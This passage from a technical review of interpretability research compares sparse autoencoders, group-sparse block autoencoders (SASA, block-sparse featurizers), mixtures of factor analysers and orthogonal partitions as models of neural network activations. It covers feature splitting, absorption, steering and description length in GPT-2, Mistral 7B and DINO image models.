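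Fel and colleagues also prove that if each head can produce any set of weights, the outputs can reach every point inside the Minkowski sum, apart from limiting cases at its boundary. DINOv2-B cannot meet this condition because its heads use queries of 64 numbers, so the scores for 261 tokens can vary in at most 64 dimensions. Counting a shift common to all scores, which softmax ignores, raises the limit to 65. The outputs still lie inside the sum, but this alone is a weak restriction, because any bounded set of points lies inside some convex hull.

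### Evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues report three observations from the last layer of DINOv2-B. They first compared straight lines between tokens with paths made of short steps between neighbouring tokens. The straight lines soon left the region where real activations lie, while the stepwise paths stayed close to it, partly by construction, since each step joins two real activations. The result for straight lines does not fit well with a single Minkowski sum of convex hulls, because such a sum is convex and so contains every straight line between its points. It fits better with a union of several such sums, one for each active set, which Fel and colleagues allow for.

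They also fitted ten archetypes to the tokens of each image. Weighted averages of these archetypes reconstructed the tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder did, but the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around their mean, so PCA with nine components would reconstruct the same tokens at least as well in squared error. The result therefore confirms that tokens within an image vary along few dimensions, but does not establish that they are mixtures of archetypes. They also fitted only one convex hull per image, so the experiment does not test whether activations are sums of points from several hulls.

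Finally, the archetypes formed blocks, and those within a block tended to be active together, as might happen if each block belonged to a separate hull. The researchers had first sorted the archetypes by clustering, which tends to make blocks more visible. The sparse autoencoder's latents showed no such clear blocks.

Fel and colleagues caution that this evidence is preliminary, observational and from one model, and that other geometries could also explain it. They present the hypothesis as a refinement of the idea of sparse directions.

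### What the hypothesis would mean for clustering and steering

If the hypothesis is correct, clustering whole activations would have the same problem as in the sum model. Five active hulls with ten archetypes each have 50 archetypes in total, but 100,000 combinations of one archetype from each hull. Mixtures between archetypes would also blur the boundaries between clusters.

Even a perfect description of the possible activations would not determine which hulls produced them. Fel and colleagues prove that different collections of hulls can have the same Minkowski sum. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. An analyst who knew only the hexagon could not tell whether the network had two features with three archetypes each or three features with two each. Knowing how often activations occur in different parts of the hexagon might help, but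 using this information would require assumptions about how the features vary. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers, which contain information about the separate terms that is lost in their sum.

The same ambiguity affects steering. Adding larger and larger multiples of a direction would eventually push an activation out of its hull. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why strong steering often stops helping or makes results worse. They propose moving towards an archetype and stopping there, but they derive this from their hypothesis and report no steering experiment that tests it. In a sum of hulls, steering should change only one term. To change a rabbit into a fox, an analyst would subtract the activation's current animal term and add the fox archetype, leaving the position and depth terms unchanged. Moving the whole activation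 towards a cluster centre, as Shafran and colleagues did in language models, would also change the other terms.

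## Experiments with models that allow several active subspaces

Researchers can build the sum model into an autoencoder. The autoencoder learns blocks of directions rather than single directions, with each block meant to span one group, and it rebuilds an activation by adding vectors from a few blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi trained one such autoencoder, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), on language models. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), some of whom had earlier proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, developed similar networks in *Structuring Sparsity*, mainly for image models.

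### How a group-sparse autoencoder encodes an activation

Suppose there are K blocks of r directions each. The autoencoder processes an activation x in four steps:

1. For each block k, multiply x by an encoder matrix to get r coordinates, pₖ = Eₖx.
2. Compute the length of each block's coordinates, ‖pₖ‖.
3. Keep the s blocks with the largest lengths and set the coordinates of all the others to zero.
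4. Multiply each remaining block's coordinates by its decoder matrix and add the results, x̂ = Σ Dₖpₖ.

In the earlier example, "Tuesday" in the council report has political content of height 1.2. If one block matches the weekday plane and another matches the politics axis, their lengths are 1 and 1.2. With s = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the political content, as a clustering method would. With s = 2, it keeps both, and their sum is the original activation.

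The coordinates can be positive or negative, and have no sparsity penalty inside a block, so every point on the weekday circle can be represented with one active block. SASA also penalizes the nuclear norm of DₖEₖ, the sum of its singular values, which helps prevent blocks from using unnecessary dimensions.

Unlike block orthogonal matching pursuit, the autoencoder chooses all s blocks at once, using lengths measured on the whole activation. If two blocks overlap, a single contribution can give both a large length.

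### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders split features

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE represents one feature with many latents, each covering a part of it. Suppose an SAE with nonnegative coefficients has to reconstruct the points of a circle of radius 1, using one latent at a time. It needs 32 directions to keep the error to at most 0.1, and 315 to keep it to at most 0.01. If it can use two latents at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

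Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that if a feature has d dimensions and at most k < d latents can be active for it, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks. For a six-dimensional feature, dividing the permitted error by ten multiplies this bound by 100,000 if only one latent can be active at a time, but by only ten if three can. The proof assumes that the feature's values fill a whole region of directions in its subspace, so it does not cover the days of the week, which seven latents could represent without error.

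The penalty on the sum of the coefficients may lead an SAE to split a feature even when it could use enough latents to represent the feature whole. For example, if a plane has two perpendicular dictionary directions, the coefficients of the point (0.71, 0.71) add up to about 1.4. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction, a single coefficient of 1 is enough, so the penalty is lower although the dictionary still spans the same plane. Dalili and Mahdavi show that any such extra direction lowers the expected loss if the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere, the coefficients are optimal and the penalty is not too strong. The argument does not cover SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising the sum of the coefficients.

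Published SAEs show some of this redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the SAEs' dictionary directions and counted how many dimensions each cluster needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio of directions to dimensions was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B.

However, splitting is not inevitable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defines a curved shape, such as a circle, as compactly captured when a small fixed set of latents can reconstruct every point on it. Its main theorem applies to a shape in a k-dimensional subspace that k dictionary directions span exactly. An idealised sparse decoder captures this shape if the reconstruction error is low and the largest cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a plane and 0.09 for six dimensions. A dictionary with many neighbouring directions around a circle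 exceeds it. The theorem covers the idealised decoder and does not establish the same result for a trained encoder.

In the study's constructed data, shapes were captured best when about four latents could be active. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, many redundant latents were active for every point. Trained SAEs mostly showed a mixture that the study calls dilution, in which some latents respond to a short stretch of a shape and others to much of it.

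An analyst can also try to group the latents that belong to the same shape after training. The study fitted an Ising model, a model of pairwise interactions from physics, to records of which latents were active together. On constructed data, this recovered the set of latents for each shape. The study also suggests that clustering dictionary directions by their cosines, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss some sets, because latents that cover one shape need not point in similar directions.

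### SASA on GPT-2

The main test compared SASA with three ordinary SAEs on layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2. The ordinary SAEs were TopK, which keeps the largest latents for each token, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one. All four autoencoders had 24,576 directions and were trained on 300 million tokens of web text. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 blocks of six and kept 20 blocks per token, which gave it 120 coefficients. To match this, the ordinary SAEs kept about 120 latents.

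One of the measures is absorption, which occurs when a feature is present but the latents that usually represent it are weak or inactive because more specific latents represent it instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might be inactive on "short" because a latent for that word already represents its first letter. Anyone relying on the S latent would then miss some of the words. Full absorption counts the cases where all the usual latents are inactive, while mean absorption measures how much of the feature other latents represent.

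| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Mean absorption, ten families of words | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Next-word prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, months, countries and colours. Dalili and Mahdavi chose one SASA block or up to six SAE latents that detected a family, then trained a classifier on their coordinates to predict which member the text mentioned. For next-word prediction, a score of 100% means no loss, and 0% means that replacing the activation did as much damage as setting it to zero. On this scale, SASA lost 1.3% and the best SAE lost 0.3%. The descriptions may be less accurate because one block can hold several related things.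 For instance, one SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own area of the block.

The first-letter test is the fairest absorption comparison because it scores single coordinates for every model, including SASA. The family test compares a whole SASA block with single latents, and a block with six directions is more likely to respond to every member of a family. With two directions per block instead of six, SASA loses most of its advantage on the family test. Its mean family absorption rises from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to that of the best SAE, while its mean first-letter absorption rises only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

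The member test allows each model the same number of directions, but its selection rule also favours blocks because it requires a latent to be active on at least half of a family's examples. If the days are equally common, a latent that responds only to Monday is active on about a seventh of weekday mentions. The test would exclude it, although seven such latents would identify the day perfectly. The test therefore shows that the latents that detect a family carry less information about its members than a block does, but not that the SAE has lost this information. With up to 24 directions, SASA's accuracy rose to 94.8% and that of the best SAE to 86.7%.

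### How the results depend on s and on block width

Nobody knows how many groups are active in a real activation, so the researchers have to choose s, and the choice matters a great deal for SASA. The next table gives SASA's mean absorption with 24,576 directions. The value in brackets is the lowest for any ordinary SAE with the same number of coefficients.

| Blocks kept (s) | First letters | Families |
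|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% (9.1%) | 5.5% (32.0%) |
| 20 | 11.3% (21.7%) | 23.9% (46.4%) |
| 40 | 21.5% (23.1%) | 45.7% (54.3%) |

SASA's large advantage on first letters appears only at s = 20. At s = 10 BatchTopK does better, and at s = 40 the difference between SASA and TopK is about the size of the variation between training runs. Even at s = 20, TopK had lower mean first-letter absorption than SASA in dictionaries half and twice as large. SASA's advantage on families is more consistent, although it nearly disappears in the largest dictionary at s = 40, where SASA scores 58.1% and TopK 58.6%.

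These numbers do not identify the true s, because family absorption is lowest when few blocks are active, but fewer blocks also preserve less of the activation. With 12,288 directions, raising s from 10 to 40 increased the next-word prediction score from 97.3% to 99.3%.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested constructed data in which they knew the subspaces and the correct s. Each activation was a sum of four out of 256 features, which had between one and 16 dimensions. Four features with 16 dimensions need 64 coefficients. When a TopK SAE could use 64, it represented a 16-dimensional feature with about 32 directions. With only 32 coefficients, it spread the feature over 647 directions and captured 47% of its variance. SASA with blocks of width 16 needed 1.2 blocks for such a feature and captured 96% of the variance. With blocks of width 8, it needed 2.1 and captured 83%. Both versions kept four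 blocks, which was the right number for width 16. At width 8, a 16-dimensional feature takes up two of the four, which probably explains part of the loss.

The nuclear-norm penalty only partly adjusts a block's width to the dimension of its feature. In a second constructed data set, blocks matched to one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions without the penalty and 4.2 with it. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features used about eight in both cases.

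### What the recovery theorem covers

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best possible SASA recovers a feature's subspace under narrow conditions: only one feature is present, its values are spread evenly over a sphere, only one block can be active, and the block is at least as wide as the feature. If the penalty is positive but not too large, every optimal solution sends almost all activations to the same block, and that block's output spans the feature's subspace. The penalty prevents the feature from being split between blocks. If two blocks shared the sphere, each would still receive points that vary in all of the feature's dimensions, so the penalty would count those dimensions twice.

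This theorem covers only s = 1, so it does not establish that SASA can separate a sum. Dalili and Mahdavi exclude activations with several features because a proof would have to show that the encoder selects the right blocks when their contributions interfere.

The condition for recovering known groups, s < ½(1 + 1/μ), does not guarantee that SASA selects the right blocks when ten are active. In a version of SASA with ten active blocks, 0.16% of pairs among the 500 most active blocks, about 200 pairs, had a largest cosine above 0.5. At that level, the condition guarantees recovery of only one active block. The median pair had a largest cosine of 0.131, and even if no pair had exceeded this value, the condition would have guaranteed recovery of only four. SASA may still select the right blocks most of the time.

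### Steering with one block

The steering tests used Mistral 7B and a SASA with 4,096 blocks of width 8, ten of them active. In prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", the model normally gives weekday names a total probability of 90.0%. When Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block that best detected weekdays and removed its subspace from the activation at the first "Monday", the probability fell to 45.2%. For months, it fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing other blocks, removing random subspaces, or subtracting a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

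They also replaced the name with an unrelated noun and added the average contribution that the block makes at weekday or month names. At twice the normal strength, this raised the probability of a weekday name from 5.0% to 80.1% and that of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. Control vectors of the same length never raised either probability above 11.3%.

Swapping the contexts gave the most informative result for the sum model. In prompts written for weekdays, adding the month vector raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%. Adding the weekday vector in prompts written for months had a similar but somewhat weaker effect. A contribution from one context therefore works in another, as expected if activations are sums of reusable parts. The tests measured the total probability of all weekday or month names, so they do not show that a position inside the block controls which name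 the model predicts. They also do not show that the rest of the activation kept its effect. Nearly half the original probability remained after the block was removed, so the block was not the only source of the information.

### Block-sparse featurizers and a mixture on the same sums

Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the group-sparse autoencoder, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps a fixed number of blocks. The Grassmannian version also keeps a fixed number. It makes the directions inside each block perpendicular and uses the transposed decoder as its encoder, with one learned scale factor for all blocks. The group-lasso version drops blocks whose coordinate vectors are shorter than a learned threshold θ and shortens the rest by θ, so the number of active blocks, s, can vary between activations. For example,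 with θ = 0.5, a block's coordinate vector of length 2 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1.5.

The first test used constructed data that follow the sum model. The data had 128 features, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, with four active in each point. The features have about 237 dimensions in total but share a 128-dimensional space, so this test involves superposition, unlike the clustering simulations described earlier.

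For each feature, Fel and colleagues found the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, and measured the share of variance in the feature's contribution that the block reproduced (R²). They allowed the ordinary SAE as many directions for each feature as the feature had dimensions. They also tested a mixture of factor analysers, the single-subspace model that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models.

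| Method | Recovery (R²) |
|---|---|
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |
| The mixture's subspaces, added together | 0.88 |
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |

The mixture does badly because it averages its components instead of adding them. Suppose a point is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one from each of two components, and the mixture gives each component a probability of one half. The average contains both vectors at half their length, leaving a quarter of the point's squared length unexplained. Using only one component leaves half unexplained. A separate, wider component for each active set would avoid this, but there are about 10.7 million possible active sets and only 300,000 training points.

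Fel and colleagues got the value of 0.88 by keeping the subspaces that the mixture had learned but choosing several for each point and fitting their coordinates together, in some cases after a short extra round of training. The mixture had therefore learned many useful subspaces, and its main flaw was allowing only one per point. This result suggests that mixtures already trained on language models could be checked with little computation by selecting several regions' subspaces for each activation, adding their contributions, and measuring how far the error falls. Fel and colleagues warn that adding the subspaces contradicts the assumptions of the mixture that produced them, so they treat the method as a heuristic.

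The data followed the sum model by design, so the test can show which method succeeds when that model is true, but not whether real activations follow it.

### A re-analysis finds that blocks also split

Two months later, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the experiment with the Grassmannian version on nearly the same data, again with 128 features and four active at a time. Their blocks recovered the features with an average R² of 0.77, well below the earlier range of 0.93 to 0.97.

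Interference explains little of the difference. Together, the other three contributions add about 3 × 3/128 = 7% of a typical contribution's squared length to a three-dimensional block, so a featurizer that had the correct subspaces and selected the right blocks would reach about 0.93. The rest of the loss comes largely from splitting. Some features took two blocks to recover instead of one, and a few could not be recovered even with eight. The features that split varied across ten training runs, and every feature had a single good block in at least one run.

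The two teams used different settings, which may matter. Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best setting, which for the vanilla version meant blocks of width 4. Jerpelea and Ananthram mostly used one setting, with width 3, and their formula for the featurizer leaves out the learned scale factor. Neither work shows which difference is responsible. In both, blocks beat ordinary SAEs. In the re-analysis, the SAE reached 0.36, or at most 0.65 when its latents were grouped by their activity. When some features tended to occur together, the best grouping method fell to 0.59 while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

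An SAE splits a circle into many neighbouring directions, each active on its own stretch. When a feature is split between blocks, there are usually two, nearly perpendicular to each other, that represent different dimensions of the feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks first moved towards the same feature and began to overlap, then separated. They suggest that each block learns most from what the other misses, but say they do not fully understand the process.

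Changing the number of blocks to 128, 256 or 512 did not prevent features from splitting. Raising the number of active blocks made the splitting worse, and when the featurizer kept eight blocks for four active features, every feature split. The same problem could arise in language models, where the number of active blocks, s, is a guess. If SASA keeps 20 blocks on a token with fewer active groups, the spare blocks may represent parts of groups that one block could have represented. The increase in SASA's family absorption between s = 10 and s = 40 would fit this explanation, although absorption also rises with the number of active latents in most of the ordinary SAEs.

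Jerpelea and Ananthram propose a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. If the overlap between two blocks becomes large, the one that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. On data with correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Jerpelea and Ananthram had no success with blocks of different widths. Wide blocks won too often because they tend to be longer, but correcting for width favored narrow blocks.

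### Blocks in image models

Real activations have no true features to compare with, so Fel and colleagues measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks instead of separate directions saves the most bits in specifying which are active. Specifying 20 of SASA's 4,096 blocks takes about 179 bits, compared with about 1,090 for 120 of 24,576 separate directions.

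They applied this to the last layer of DINOv3. Removing up to 20% of the activations' variance hardly hurt classification or segmentation, so they allowed an error of that size. Grassmannian blocks with more than one direction then gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every setting, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. For the vanilla version, the best width was one to three dimensions, so single directions sometimes did as well as wider blocks. Each comparison used the same number of blocks and the same number of active blocks, so the SAE with single directions had fewer directions and coefficients in total. An SAE with the same totals as the block model would be a stronger baseline.

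Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, though the number varied. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one 16-dimensional block responded to curves of every orientation. Earlier work had described these responses as coming from a family of separate detectors. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the activation circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Representing a single angle therefore took about six dimensions, as did representing the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

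The lighting result is better evidence for separate active groups. Fel and colleagues rendered 3D models of twelve objects while moving a simulated sun, then searched DINOv3 for blocks that varied with the light. On all twelve objects, one block varied with brightness and another with the amount of shadow. A clustering with one label per patch would either ignore the lighting or need a separate cluster for each combination of object and light. Because they searched specifically for these blocks, the experiment does not show how many others are as independent of the object.

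They also moved the contribution of one block in SDXL, an image generator, and the images changed gradually between variations of a pretzel, a hat or a cup of coffee. They present these results as examples and do not compare them numerically with other steering methods. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features they examined in DINOv3 and CLIP were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. They describe these experiments briefly and give no effect sizes.

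The two main proposals also differ on where blocks are appropriate. Dalili and Mahdavi present them as suited to language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit if applied directly to language or video, because activations there may have a structure in time that blocks don't capture. Blocks showed some benefits in GPT-2, but no one has yet measured whether they shorten the description of language activations as they do for DINOv3.

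### A partition with every subspace active

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, use a sum without sparsity. They learn a rotation of the activation space and divide the rotated coordinates into sets. Each set defines a subspace, the subspaces are exactly orthogonal, and every activation has a component in each of them. If Rᵢ contains the directions of subspace i, then

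x = Σ RᵢRᵢᵀx, with the sum running over all the subspaces.

There is no active set to infer, and the components always add up exactly to x. This is true for any rotation, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that a partition is right, and the choice has to depend on some other property of the components. A weekday subspace would also have a component at tokens unrelated to weekdays, and an analyst would have to interpret that component.

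The subspaces are orthogonal, so GPT-2 has room for only 128 of them if each has six dimensions. A partition can therefore hold more features than dimensions only if several features share a subspace, which is easiest for features that never occur together. Ghahramani's cooperative vector quantizer has a similar structure.

The designs thus make very different assumptions:

| Design | Active subspaces | Width | Orthogonality |
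|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1 | 10 | not required |
| SASA on GPT-2 | 20 of 4,096 | at most 6 | not required |
| Block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 | 8 to 64 of up to 32,768 | 1 to 32 | only inside Grassmannian blocks |
| Orthogonal partition | all | widths add up to the dimension of the space | exact between subspaces |

### Sums against mixtures at equal description length

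Deciding between a mixture and a sum on real activations would require giving both models the same number of bits. None of the works on group-sparse autoencoders described above clearly reports such a test. Fel and colleagues come closest by comparing the description lengths of Grassmannian featurizers and mixtures of factor analysers. The mixtures had long descriptions because they gave some weight to many components. Keeping only one component made the descriptions much shorter and hardly changed the accuracy. But Fel and colleagues do not specify which activations they used or report accuracies at a matched length.

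Dalili and Mahdavi fitted what they call a mixture of subspaces to raw GPT-2 activations. They divided the activations into 256 clusters by k-means and found 16 principal components in each. The mixture captured 84.0% of the variance in new activations, compared with 74.5% for 256 principal components of the whole data set. However, they reconstructed each activation as a sum of components from up to 16 of these subspaces, and they do not report how much variance a single subspace per activation would capture. Repeating the experiment with one, two, four and eight subspaces per activation would show how much the additional ones contribute.

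Matching the description lengths would change the comparison considerably. If each coordinate takes 4 bits, SASA needs 179 bits to identify the active blocks for a GPT-2 activation and 480 for their 120 coordinates, 659 in total. A mixture with 32,000 regions of ten dimensions each needs about 55. To use the same number of bits as SASA, each region would need about 161 dimensions, and the mixture would then have about 210 times as many basis vectors to learn. A fair test would also have to count these basis vectors, and would probably use far fewer regions, each with many more dimensions than those Shafran and colleagues used.
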